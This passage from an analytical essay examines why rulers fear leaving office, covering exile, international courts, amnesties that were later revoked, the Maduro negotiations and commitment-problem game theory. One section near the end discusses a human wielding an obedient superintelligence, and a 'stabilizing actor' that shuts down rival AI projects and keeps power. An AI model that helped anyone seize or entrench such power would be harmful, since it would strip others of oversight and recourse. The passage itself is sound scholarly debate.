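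For wars that began between 1960 and 1997, the coefficient is −0.231, with a standard error of 0.173. Krcmaric treats this as no relationship because it is not statistically significant. But it has the same sign as the coefficient for later wars, and it implies that the daily chance of peace was about a fifth lower under culpable leaders. The two coefficients differ by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.32, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The data therefore show that recent wars last longer under culpable leaders, but they don't clearly show that this pattern began in 1998.

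The distinction matters because hard wars may cause both the killing and the delay. A government that cannot defeat a guerrilla movement may massacre the villagers who feed it, and the war may drag on because the movement is hard to defeat. That would have been as true in 1975 as in 2005, so only a change after 1998 would point to international courts. The evidence for such a change is much weaker here than for exile.

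Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, kept the finding about longer wars but added evidence that the same threat deters atrocities. Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017) tests the court's influence more directly, in civil wars where the ICC became involved. ICC involvement can give government and rebel leaders a reason to keep fighting, but the effect depends on how much punishment they already face at home.

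### Dictators with no party or army to protect them

A ruler who stays in the country after leaving office depends on allies there for protection. If a former dictator's party can still win elections, or his generals can still threaten a coup, the new government must take them seriously. A *personalist* dictator, whose regime rests on himself rather than on a party or an army, usually has no such allies. If fear of punishment keeps dictators in power, it should affect personalist ones most.

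*Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2015) tested this by looking at trials in neighbouring countries. Personalist dictatorships were less likely to become democracies when their neighbours prosecuted human rights abusers. Neighbours' prosecutions had no such effect on other dictatorships. An earlier version, *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (Escriba-Folch and Wright, 2011), also found that neighbours' trials did not affect whether one dictatorship replaced another, which makes sense if dictators mostly expect prosecution from democracies.

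This evidence is in some ways more persuasive than the study of exile, because it doesn't depend on a single year. The most obvious bias would also work against the finding. A country that is trying its old rulers has often just become a democracy, and one would expect its example to encourage democracy next door, but personalist regimes moved in the opposite direction. These regimes differ from other dictatorships in more than their lack of protectors, so the result doesn't prove that a guarantee would work. But it suggests that personalist dictators need one most, because they will probably need protection from somebody else, while a dictator with a strong party may already have enough at home.

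Sikkink and Kim (2009) provide the best-known evidence that trials do no such harm. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, they compared countries in transition to democracy or peace and found less repression where courts had prosecuted officials. They concluded that the spread of trials had not had the perverse effects critics feared. But their sample includes only countries where a transition had already begun. If fear of trial persuades a dictator to stay, his country never enters the sample. Their finding may be right about new democracies but tell us little about whether rulers are afraid to leave.

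Escribà-Folch and Wright think both results are correct and have the same cause. Trials make repression riskier, which restrains officials in new democracies but also gives an unprotected dictator in a neighboring country a reason to stay in power. They see this as another case of time inconsistency, since outsiders want the threat of punishment to be believable before the abuses but not once they need the dictator to leave.

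More recently, *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi, Sikkink and others, 2019) also described the evidence on trials, amnesties and similar measures as mixed. Lopez and Dancy (2026) used global data on prosecutions of officials in their own countries' courts to study the effects on democracy. They found that trials for human rights violations were associated with some good outcomes, but they call the overall result a "paradox". Both works examine how trials affect a country, not whether a ruler under threat will go abroad.

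### A model in which courts prolong no one's rule

Gilligan (2006), in *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a court like the ICC need not keep any ruler in office longer. The players are a leader who may be overthrown and a foreign state that can offer him asylum. The foreign state would rather give the leader a comfortable exile than see him stay in power.

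In the stay-or-leave example, safe exile is worth 40 and staying is worth 200s − 100, where s is the chance of keeping power. Suppose imprisonment in The Hague is worth −50, which is worse than exile but better than facing a mob.

| Chance of keeping power (s) | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Goes into exile | Surrenders to the court |
| 0.25 to 0.70 | Goes into exile | Goes into exile |
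| Above 0.70 | Stays | Stays |

A ruler with almost no hope of survival would rather surrender to the court than stay, so the foreign state can get him out without offering asylum. A ruler with a moderate chance of survival would rather fight than go to prison, so the foreign state still has to offer asylum, and he accepts it. The court therefore punishes the weakest rulers without giving anyone a new reason to stay. Gilligan adds that it may deter some atrocities.

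The argument depends on asylum remaining safe once a ruler has accepted it. Krcmaric objects that Gilligan assumes a host can shelter a wanted man without consequences, when other governments can punish it for doing so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the host will eventually hand the ruler to the court. Exile is then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50, or 13, and a ruler will accept it only if s is below about 0.57. Rulers with s between 0.57 and 0.70 would leave if asylum were safe, but with this risk they stay. Krcmaric and Gilligan disagree mainly about how reliably hosts keep their promises. Nigeria gave Liberia's Charles Taylor asylum in 2003 and gave him up under American pressure three years later, which supports Krcmaric's assumption.

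In Duck of Minerva's *Fuzzy Logic* (2008), Charli Carpenter questions the other half of the model, the idea that foreign governments offer asylum because they want an abusive ruler out of power. She asks why, if they cared about that, they would wait until he was about to fall. She suspects that many offers come from personal ties between heads of government. A friend's offer would not disappear just because the court could imprison the ruler instead, so the court might catch fewer weak rulers than Gilligan expects. Krcmaric noted in 2014 that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal.

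### Why culpable rebels flee more

In *The Narrowing Path* (2024), Myung Jung Kim traced 434 rebel leaders from 238 groups and found that 93 had gone into exile at least once after their conflict began. Leaders with atrocities on their records were more likely to flee when their home country's laws required punishment for war crimes, and when the ICC became more involved there. One might expect the opposite if international justice makes exile dangerous. Kim puts the increase in the yearly chance of exile at about 1% for the laws and 1.5% for the court. Rebel leaders without such records showed no similar pattern.

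Rebel leaders lack the police and army that protect a sitting ruler, and have traditionally relied on amnesties to end a war safely. International law now makes amnesties for serious crimes harder to grant and easier to overturn, so staying home has become more dangerous for rebel leaders who committed such crimes. After the ICC revealed a warrant for another Congolese commander in 2008, Laurent Nkunda, who led a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said he distrusted the government's amnesty promises. He fled to Rwanda in January 2009.

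Both groups therefore seem to avoid the place where they most expect punishment, abroad for the ruler and at home for the rebel. Kim's definition of culpability is also much broader than Krcmaric's. It covers any leader whose group appears in Amnesty International's annual reports for a human rights violation, and 56% of the rebel leaders meet it. The findings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A credible amnesty might keep a rebel leader at home, while a ruler in office needs protection that will still work after he gives up the army. A ruler whose army has already deserted him is in much the same position as the rebel, and may well flee.

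Kim's evidence on destinations is closer to Krcmaric's account. After 1998, culpable rebel leaders tended to avoid countries whose courts could try foreigners for war crimes committed elsewhere, while other rebel leaders did not. Leaders whose groups had killed more than 50 civilians in a year also avoided ICC members, although this result was not statistically significant under the broader definition of culpability. The size of the ICC effect is not meaningful. The coefficient of about −16 implies odds millions of times lower, and estimates this extreme usually occur when the data contain no cases of a particular kind, here probably leaders of such groups fleeing to ICC members.

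Russia shelters Assad and India shelters Hasina, and neither country belongs to the ICC. But both rulers had long-standing allies there, so we can't tell from their choices how much the court mattered.

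## Checking for motives other than fear

The studies of exile and civil war suggest that fear keeps some rulers in power. But they describe averages, and a mediator deals with one person, who may have other reasons for staying. In the stay-or-leave example, a ruler with an even chance of keeping power will leave if the guarantee is good enough. If he valued office at more than 180 instead of 100, he would prefer staying even to a perfectly safe retirement, so a guarantee of safety alone would not persuade him.

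### What else keeps rulers in office

Office brings income and status that a ruler may have no other way to get. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, Baturo traced what 1,171 leaders did after leaving power between 1960 and 2010. Of those who escaped jail and exile, almost half stayed in politics and nearly a third retired completely. Only 8% went into business and 4% into international organisations, and business careers were most common in rich Western countries. Baturo argues that leaders find it easier to go when they can expect a career afterwards, especially if they have seen their predecessors get one. This is plausible but hard to prove, because democracies offer former leaders both better careers and more safety.

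A ruler who stays for the income and status should be more willing to leave if offered a better retirement, such as a large pension or a prominent post abroad. A frightened ruler should care more about who will protect him and for how long, and should be willing to give up money for a protector he trusts. Stolen wealth makes the two motives harder to tell apart, because a ruler who insists on keeping his fortune may want the money or may want to avoid an investigation that would start with it.

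Followers can also pressure a ruler to stay. Ministers, generals and relatives may expect prison under the next government, and the exile in Jeddah covered only one family. Those who command troops may be able to stop the ruler from leaving at all. These followers are also afraid, but a guarantee for the ruler alone doesn't protect them, and may increase their fear by removing the man who did. Two signs of this pressure are that the ruler keeps asking for terms that cover other people, and that he agrees to things in private but backs out after talking to his generals.

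Some rulers believe, or say they believe, that no successor can be trusted. Baturo recalls Barack Obama telling African leaders in 2015 that a president who claims only he can hold the nation together has failed to build one. A frightened ruler will also want to choose his successor, since a loyal one is less likely to prosecute him. A mediator could tell the two motives apart by proposing a capable successor who owes the ruler nothing, together with protection provided from outside the country. A ruler held back by fear can accept that offer, but one who trusts nobody else with the country will object to every candidate.

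A ruler may also be attached to a project, such as a revolution or an unfinished war. He will then probably ask for time, or for a promise that the work will continue, and leaving should become easier for him as the work nears completion. Lee Kuan Yew gave up Singapore's premiership in 1990 after 31 years but stayed on as a minister, which let him keep some influence over the state he had built. If a ruler keeps postponing the completion date, the project is probably an excuse. A ruler may also be attached to a place, as Gaddafi perhaps was.

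Rulers' own accounts of their motives are weak evidence, because duty sounds better than greed and admitting fear looks weak. A more informative test is to improve one part of an offer, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the ruler's answer changes.

### A cash prize for leaving on time

The Ibrahim Prize comes close to doing this with money. Mo Ibrahim, a British-Sudanese telecoms billionaire, created it in 2006 for former African heads of state or government. According to Campbell's *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*, it pays winners $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Candidates must have won a democratic election, served no longer than the constitution allows and left office within the past three years. An independent committee must also judge their leadership exceptional.

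From 2007 to 2024, the committee chose a winner in six years and no one in the other twelve. It also gave Nelson Mandela an honorary award in 2007. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced that there would be no winner for 2024, the fourth year in a row without one.

A leader can leave office on time and still not receive the prize. John Kufuor of Ghana stepped down in January 2009 after two terms, and the committee made no award that year or the next. The years without an award are therefore better evidence of the committee's standards than of whether money can persuade rulers to leave. *Golden Handcuffs* (Klaas, The Globalist, 2017) describes the prize as a kind of golden parachute that usually goes unclaimed, which makes it sound as if leaders had turned the money down to stay in office.

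The uncertainty also makes the incentive much smaller than it looks. A laureate who lives for 25 years after winning receives $8 million. A president who thinks he has a one in ten chance of winning should value the prize at about $800,000, and he has to give up office before he finds out whether he has won. Frankel, in *The Ibrahim Prize for Excellence among African Leaders*, reports that the foundation cares less about a country's ranking than about whether its leader served honourably and made things better. This may be a fair way to judge a career, but it gives a president little idea of his chances.

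No published study appears to have measured whether the prize changed any leader's decision. *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (Africa Is Country, 2021) argues that the prize has had no visible effect, and that $5 million was always far less than a president can make in power. It cites Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, which classed 14 African countries as "Not Free" in 2006 and 20 in 2021. But it also blames the financial crisis and the West's focus on terrorism for the decline, and no one knows how many leaders would have overstayed without the prize.

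The winners don't settle the matter either. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, the first of them, left office in 2005, before the prize existed. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect points out that Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger respected a two-term limit in a country that the Economist Intelligence Unit classed as authoritarian. He knew about the money, but nothing shows that it influenced him.

Some critics call the prize a bribe for doing what leaders ought to do anyway. Project Syndicate's *African Leaders’ Eyes on the Prize* replies that this hardly matters if the money keeps a leader honest. That is reasonable only if the money works, and paying every president who leaves on time would be a better test of that. Even then, the result would apply mainly to leaders with fairly clean records, because those with the most to fear from leaving would rarely qualify.

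### What Maduro turned down

Nicolás Maduro, who had governed Venezuela since 2013, had a lot to fear. By late 2025 the United States was offering $50 million for information leading to his arrest and threatening to attack Venezuela. On 21 November he spoke to Donald Trump by phone for less than 15 minutes.

Baird Maritime's *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call. Options narrow for Venezuela leader* is a Reuters report based on four people briefed on the call. Maduro said he would leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, including the removal of all American sanctions and an end to his case at the ICC. He also asked for the United States to lift sanctions on more than 100 officials and for his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to govern until new elections. Trump rejected most of these requests and gave him a week to go with his family to any country he liked, but Maduro stayed.

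In a different account, which the Latin Times relayed from the Miami Herald, Maduro offered free elections but refused to resign immediately and wanted to keep control of the armed forces. This sounds more like a man trying to keep power, although an army can also protect a former ruler from his successors.

More offers followed in December. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture* summarises a Washington Post investigation that reported Russia was ready to take Maduro in, let him keep his money and have Vladimir Putin guarantee his security. A senior Vatican cardinal described the Russian offer to the American ambassador on Christmas Eve, though the Vatican later complained that the published details misrepresented the conversation. The Latin Times (2026) cites a New York Times report that Maduro also refused an offer of exile in Turkey late that month.

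On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Maduro and his wife at a military complex in Caracas, according to Business Today (2026). They flew the couple to New York, where Maduro faced narco-terrorism conspiracy charges. Venezuela's high court named Rodríguez interim president, according to Fortune (2026).

Maduro's demands in November, as Reuters reported them, reflected his own fear and that of his colleagues. The amnesty and the ICC case concerned his safety, and the list of officials concerned theirs. Trump's counter-offer covered the journey into exile but not the years afterwards. Even a more generous offer could not have ended the ICC case, because the United States has no authority over the court. Maduro therefore had good reason to distrust the offer.

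Distrust explains his conduct in December less well. Russia, which is outside the ICC, had already sheltered Assad for a year. For a ruler who mainly feared punishment, this was probably about as good an offer as he could get. Maduro may still have doubted it, since Moscow was negotiating with Washington over Ukraine and could have traded him away. But the Post's investigation suggests a simpler reason, which is that Maduro thought the November call had gone well and calculated that he could survive until the next elections. In the inequality, he had a high s, and a guarantee has the least effect when s is high.

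Maduro most likely stayed because he expected, wrongly, to keep power. This explanation doesn't require him to have loved office unusually much, because even a ruler who likes it only moderately will stay if he thinks nobody can remove him. A more accurate idea of what was coming might have done more to change his mind than a better guarantee.

This conclusion depends on accounts from American officials and unnamed sources, some of whom wanted to show that they had tried everything. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Maduro had received "very generous offers". Trump himself, quoted by LiberoReporter (2026), said "I didn't want to negotiate." The most informative test would have been to grant the amnesty Maduro asked for in November and see whether he left, but Trump refused. Washington later worked with Rodríguez, so it could accept at least one of Maduro's conditions.

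### Would a perfectly secure ruler step down?

Maduro misjudged his chance of keeping power, but a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might be right to think that keeping power is almost certain. In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it debated what one person would do with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that followed that person's orders. They exchanged and revised their statements for about a month and still disagreed when they published them. Both would prefer that nobody build such a system, or that it act on human morality instead of one person's instructions.

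Herd argues that fear and competition make rulers cruel. Every ruler in history could lose power, and many expected torture or death for themselves and their families if they did. Rulers also needed other people's labour and land, and their advisers lied to them. An obedient superintelligence would remove all of these pressures. Its controller would have no rivals, could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so he expects most rulers would become better over decades of complete security. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, though he stresses his uncertainty. The main remaining risk is that a sadist or someone with no empathy gets control.

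Cousin_it replies that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power to hold them to account. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Because the same man ruled both, neither his character nor his general fear of losing power can explain the difference. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligent machines would need nothing from his subjects. Cousin_it is not reassured, because the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, though Herd points out that it did want their land.

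Herd and Cousin_it also disagree about whether a superintelligence would give its owner honest advice. Herd expects it to, unless the owner orders it to flatter. Cousin_it expects the owner to give that order, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. Another participant doubts that comfort improves anyone, since people often examine themselves only when something has gone wrong.

Leopold's case shows that being safe from his victims is not enough to make a ruler kind. Neither his case nor any other in history can show what happens when the ruler also has nothing to gain from them. Herd's prediction therefore depends mostly on general psychology, and 90% seems too confident for a situation nobody has ever been in.

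Neither writer says much about stepping down, so the implications for a handover are inference. If Herd is right, the ruler is kind because he is safe, and leaving would take that safety away. If he is certain of keeping power but values dominance as little as the reluctant group in the earlier example, he will step down only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 0.14, so a guarantee could persuade him to leave. He could also sincerely believe that power is safest with him, because rivals competing to replace him would face the pressures that Herd thinks corrupt people. Herd doubts that a secure ruler would commit himself in advance to any particular future, since he would give up freedom by doing so.

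If cousin_it is right, waiting for the ruler to improve is a mistake. His abuses would accumulate and give him more to fear from leaving, as in Basu's model, while his grip on power gave him less reason to go. It would be better to arrange his exit before his position became secure. Cousin_it's argument also applies to the ruler after he retires. If he passed all his power to one successor, he would be as helpless as his subjects had been, so dividing it among several holders would be safer for him.

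A stabilizing actor would be especially likely to distrust its successors, because it would have shut down rival AI projects on the grounds that others could not be trusted with the technology. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this distrust was still an honest judgement or had become an excuse for keeping power. It would help if the actor stated, before the shutdown, the conditions under which it would hand over power and who would decide whether they had been met. If it later rejected those conditions despite good protection against retaliation, it would probably be staying for some reason other than fear.

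## Why promises of amnesty are broken

If a ruler stays in office because he fears punishment, his opponents can promise not to punish him. But the promise has a commitment problem, because he must leave office before they keep it.

### A game in three moves

Suppose the opposition promises the ruler safety, and he then decides whether to leave. If he leaves, the opposition forms a government and either keeps its promise or breaks it. By breaking it, the government gains g, for example by winning the gratitude of victims or removing a possible rival. It also loses c, for example if soldiers loyal to the old ruler revolt. The government keeps its promise only if c is at least as large as g.

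Suppose g is 5. While the ruler commands the army, trying to arrest him would start a fight, so c is 8 and he is safe. Once he has left and the soldiers obey someone else, c falls to 2, and breaking the promise brings a net gain of 3. The table uses the ruler's values from the stay-or-leave example, with a 50% chance that he keeps power. The opposition values his staying at 0 and a deal that holds at 10. The two columns use separate scales.

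| Outcome | Value to the ruler | Value to the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| He stays | 0 | 0 |
| He leaves and the government keeps its promise | 40 | 10 |
| He leaves and the government breaks its promise | −100 | 13 |

Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. The new government gets 13 if it breaks its promise and 10 if it keeps it, so it breaks it. The ruler foresees this. He expects −100 if he steps down and 0 if he stays, so he stays. Both sides end up with 0, although both would have preferred a deal worth 40 to him and 10 to the new government. A more sincere promise would not help, because he expects that the government will still gain by breaking it once he has left.

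Now suppose that someone the government doesn't control will impose a penalty of 4 if it breaks the promise. The government's loss from a breach rises to 6, so a breach is worth only 9 to it, while keeping its word is worth 10. The ruler therefore leaves. Although the penalty threatens only the opposition, the opposition gains from it, because it gets 10 instead of 0 and never incurs the penalty. A sincere opposition should therefore ask for the penalty, and a refusal gives the ruler some evidence that the opposition may plan to break its promise.

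A penalty of 4 leaves little margin. The gain from punishing a ruler can grow after he leaves office, for instance if investigators find a mass grave or his crimes become the deciding issue in an election. If g rises to 7, the government will break the promise despite the penalty. The penalty therefore has to exceed the largest gain a future government is likely to face.

### Promises that honest people break

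The same problem arises without dictators. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that wants only what is best for society. They call its policy consistent if, in each period, the government makes the best choice given everything that has already happened and expects to choose the same way later. They proved that a consistent policy generally produces worse results than a plan the government could fix in advance.

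Their example of patents is close to an amnesty. A government promises an inventor a monopoly to encourage the work. Once the invention exists, society would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that reconsidered at that point would withdraw the patent, and inventors who expected this would not do the work. Likewise, a government promises amnesty to get a ruler to step down, but has a reason to withdraw it once the ruler has gone.

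The difference between the two ways of choosing is a single term in an equation. Let π be the severity of the ruler's punishment, x his readiness to leave and S the benefit to society. A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's condition for the best plan is

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of a slightly harsher punishment. The second is its effect through the ruler's decision, which is negative because expecting a harsher punishment makes him less willing to leave. Once he has left, the punishment can no longer affect that decision, so the second term disappears. The government then raises π until ∂S/∂π alone is zero, which makes the punishment harsher than the one it would have been wise to promise.

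The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem can arise without a conflict between government and citizens or any unforeseen event. It treats present and future policymakers as separate players in a game. Kydland and Prescott write that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect decisions people make today, not because policymakers are shortsighted.

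Daniel Sutter's *Settling Old Scores* (1995) is about the same difficulty at the end of authoritarian rule, when the departing side wants a guarantee and the new government has grievances against it. The problem is probably worse there than in economic policy. A central bank makes decisions every few weeks, so it can build a reputation for keeping its word, but a country may remove a dictator only once in a generation. The departing ruler also has to trust a government run by enemies.

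### When one side has to disarm

Civil wars provide the best statistical evidence that this problem prevents deals. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. The two sides held formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and in nearly all of those they drafted at least a ceasefire. This suggests that the low settlement rate isn't explained, as was usually thought, by enemies in a civil war being unable to agree on terms.

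Walter argues that two states can make peace and keep their armies, while the parties to a civil war must merge theirs or disband them. Once a group has disarmed, it cannot punish a breach or survive an attack. She therefore expected settlements to succeed where a *guarantor*, a third party that promises to punish whoever breaks the deal, protected both sides during the transition.

All six wars with such a guarantee ended in a settlement. Of the 35 without one, 33 ended in victory for one side. Nobody negotiated in most of those 35, so a fairer comparison counts only the 17 wars with formal talks. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 440 times. The two wars settled without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, also fit the theory, since neither side in those wars had an organised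 army of its own to give up.

It is harder to show that the guarantees caused the settlements. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold. Some of the settlements also did not last. In 1972 the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed the safety of southern Sudanese rebels who laid down their arms. Soldiers overthrew him in 1974, and in 1983 Sudan's president cancelled the peace agreement and the war resumed.

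According to Walter, a believable guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish a breach, and a visible sign of resolve, such as deployed troops. In Zimbabwe in 1979, Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers in the country, some at the camps where Robert Mugabe's guerrillas assembled. Mugabe had said he would rather control the army and let his opponent Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army.

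A ruler who resigns is in much the same position as a rebel group that disarms. Leaving gradually does not solve his problem because, as Walter argues about rebels, at some point he can no longer defend himself, and the other side can wait until then. Suppose the ruler in the game hands over a quarter of the army at a time, so that what the other side loses by breaking the promise falls from 8 to 6.5, then 5, 3.5 and finally 2. The promise holds until he gives up the third quarter, and since he can foresee this, he stops halfway.

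### Amnesties that parliaments and courts undid

Argentina's military rulers gave themselves an amnesty in September 1983, weeks before the election that ended their rule. They had killed thousands of people since 1976 and had lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The Peronist candidate for president argued that no later law could undo the amnesty, but his opponent, Raúl Alfonsín, promised to annul it and won. In December the new Congress declared it void from the beginning. An ordinary repeal would not have been enough, because a defendant in Argentina can rely on the most lenient law in force since the offence. Two years later a court sentenced Jorge Videla, the first head of the military government, to life in prison.

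The events that followed look like the game with c moving up and down. Officers rebelled against further trials at Easter 1987, and by June Congress had passed a law excusing those who had followed orders. President Carlos Menem pardoned Videla in 1990. By 2003 the army no longer threatened the government, and Congress annulled the 1987 law and another that had set a deadline for new cases. The Supreme Court struck down both laws in 2005, the courts later threw out the pardons, and Videla died in prison in 2013.

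The people who would have to honour the 1983 amnesty had never agreed to it, however, so Uruguay is a better test of whether a bargain holds. Its officers negotiated their departure in 1984, and a law of 1986 shielded them from trial. Voters declined to overturn that law in 1989 and again in 2009. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against Latin American states that accept its authority, ruled against it in February 2011, and parliament set it aside that October. The amnesty did not last even with that much popular support, although 25 years may have been long enough to protect an officer who was already 60 in 1986.

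In Peru, the same regional court made the decisive ruling. In November 1991 an army death squad shot dead 15 people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima. When a judge began to investigate in 1995, President Alberto Fujimori's supporters in Congress passed an amnesty for soldiers and police, and a second law that barred judges from reviewing the first. Fujimori fled to Japan in November 2000, and in March 2001 the regional court held that both laws violated the American Convention on Human Rights and had no legal effect. The new Peruvian government had already admitted responsibility, so the court was not forcing trials on an unwilling state. Chile later extradited Fujimori, and in 2009 Peruvian judges sentenced him to 25 years in prison for crimes that included the Barrios Altos killings.

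Peru has since passed another amnesty for soldiers and police, covering 1980 to 2000. It became law on 14 August 2025, and the national ombudsman challenged it a month later (Saavedra, 2026, *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia*). All seven members of Peru's Constitutional Tribunal had voted by 2 December 2026, and it takes five votes to strike the law down (Martinez, 2026, *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law*). *Ley de Amnistía* (Chávez Cardoza, 2026) reported the next day that the Tribunal would publish its ruling before the end of the year. Even if the law survives, the soldiers who rely on it will still have to worry about the regional court that threw out the earlier amnesty.

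Senegal's recent amnesty benefited both sides. Parliament passed it in March 2024, in the last weeks of Macky Sall's presidency, to cover crimes linked to political protests since 2021. At least 65 people had died in the unrest, most from bullet wounds, according to The Star's *Senegal top court rejects bid to lift amnesty for protest deaths* (2025). The law protected members of the security forces and opened the way for the release of two jailed opposition leaders, Ousmane Sonko and Bassirou Diomaye Faye. Faye won the presidential election ten days after leaving prison.

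Senegal's new government had less reason to respect the amnesty once its leaders were free, but a full repeal would have exposed its own supporters to prosecution. In April 2025 its majority in parliament voted to remove murder, torture and forced disappearance from the amnesty, except where the acts were linked to democratic rights. The opposition saw this as a way to pursue Sall's officials while protecting Sonko's followers, according to BSS's *Senegal constitutional council overrules revised amnesty law*.

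The Constitutional Council struck down the revision three weeks later, objecting that it would still have pardoned some acts that are crimes under international law. The ruling weakened the amnesty, although news reports presented it as a victory for the law. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Senegal 2025* interprets the ruling to mean that even the original amnesty does not prevent the prosecution of killings and torture. AFP's *Senegal lays first charges over political unrest despite amnesty law* (2026) reports that Senegal charged four people over the unrest in September 2026, the first to face charges. The 2024 law is still in force, but it now offers little protection to the people who most needed it.

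Courts sometimes uphold amnesty laws. Gambia's Supreme Court did so unanimously in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). But that law only lets the president lift bans that commissions of inquiry have placed on holding public office, so it would not help a ruler who feared prison.

A government can do little to prevent such reversals, because a parliament can normally repeal what an earlier one passed. Writing the amnesty into the constitution makes repeal harder, but a large enough majority can amend the constitution, and judges may decide that the country's human rights treaties take priority. Each election also brings in people who did not make the promise. Suppose each new government has a 10% chance of breaking it. The chance that at least one does so is 27% over three governments and 34% over four. In the stay-or-leave example, a ruler with an even chance of keeping power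 leaves only if the risk of a broken promise is below about 29%. He would therefore accept the promise if he expected to live under three more governments, but not four.

### Pinochet in London

Augusto Pinochet had protected himself unusually well at home. In 1978 his government decreed an amnesty that covered most of its killings. After giving up Chile's presidency in 1990, he commanded the army for another eight years. In 1993, while civilian authorities were looking into army payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. In the game's terms, he had left office and kept c close to 8. When he gave up his command in March 1998, he became a senator for life, which gave him parliamentary immunity.

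None of this protected Pinochet in London, where he had gone for back surgery. British police arrested him on 16 October 1998 on a warrant from a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón. Chile's elected government demanded his return. He was in danger even though his own country was keeping its side of the arrangement.

An amnesty is part of one country's law, and a foreign judge applies different law. Under universal jurisdiction, a country's courts may try certain grave crimes wherever they took place, so Garzón did not need Chile's permission. A mediator might ask other governments to join in the promise, but in many countries the government cannot give orders to judges. Garzón pursued Pinochet even though Spain's state prosecutors opposed the case. A mediator also could not collect promises from every country that a retired ruler might want to visit.

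The British courts gave Garzón only part of what he wanted. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a former head of state has no immunity from prosecution for torture committed after late 1988, by which time Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the international convention against torture. The date limit removed most of the charges. A year later the British home secretary sent Pinochet home on grounds of ill health. He had spent more than 16 months in custody, mostly under house arrest.

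Pinochet's position in Chile had weakened while he was away. Chilean judges stripped him of his immunity and charged him, but he died in 2006 before any court convicted him. The foreign case had apparently made it less risky to prosecute him at home, by showing that his arrest would not bring the army onto the streets. If so, a breach in one country can weaken a promise that another country is still keeping.

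### Why Nigeria gave up Charles Taylor

A country that shelters a fallen ruler faces the same choice as the new government in the game. It gains by handing him over if powerful states want him, but it loses by doing so if it values its reputation or an old friendship.

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 and moved to a villa in the Nigerian city of Calabar. His forces had committed widespread atrocities in Liberia and neighbouring Sierra Leone. The Nigerian president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced that he would not surrender Taylor to an international court. Krcmaric recounts that human rights groups then campaigned for a trial, and Western governments demanded that Nigeria hand Taylor over to the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the United Nations had helped to create. Some of those governments had helped arrange his exile because they wanted him out of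 Liberia, but after he left they wanted him tried, which is an example of time inconsistency.

George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria gave Taylor up. In March 2006 Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked for Taylor as well, which allowed Obasanjo to say he was returning Taylor to his own country rather than surrendering him to a court. Taylor disappeared from his villa, and Nigerian border guards caught him near Cameroon on 29 March. Liberia handed him to the Special Court the same day. In 2012, when he was 64, the court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

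Taylor was not necessarily foolish to trust Nigeria. The court had announced its charges two months before he resigned, so he knew it wanted to try him, but rebels were shelling his capital. In the stay-or-leave example, a ruler with only a one in ten chance of keeping power does better to leave even if the risk of punishment is 85%. Taylor got out alive and lived comfortably for nearly three years. His handover to the court matters more as a warning to rulers in a stronger position, who can more safely refuse an offer like Nigeria's.

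A host country may also stop protecting an exiled ruler many years later, after its own government has changed. Hissène Habré, the ruler of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990 and lived there freely for most of the next 22 years. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled that Senegal must prosecute or extradite him. Macky Sall had just become Senegal's president, and his government arrested Habré in 2013. A special court in Senegal sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. The presidents who had sheltered him could not commit Sall to doing the same.

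### Private revenge

A host that keeps its word may still fail to keep an exiled ruler alive. Anastasio Somoza fled Nicaragua in July 1979 as the Sandinista rebels closed in, and Paraguay's dictator, Alfredo Stroessner, soon took him in. Stroessner had no reason to want him dead, but on 17 September 1980 a team of Argentine guerrillas ambushed Somoza's car in Asunción with rifles and a rocket launcher and killed him.

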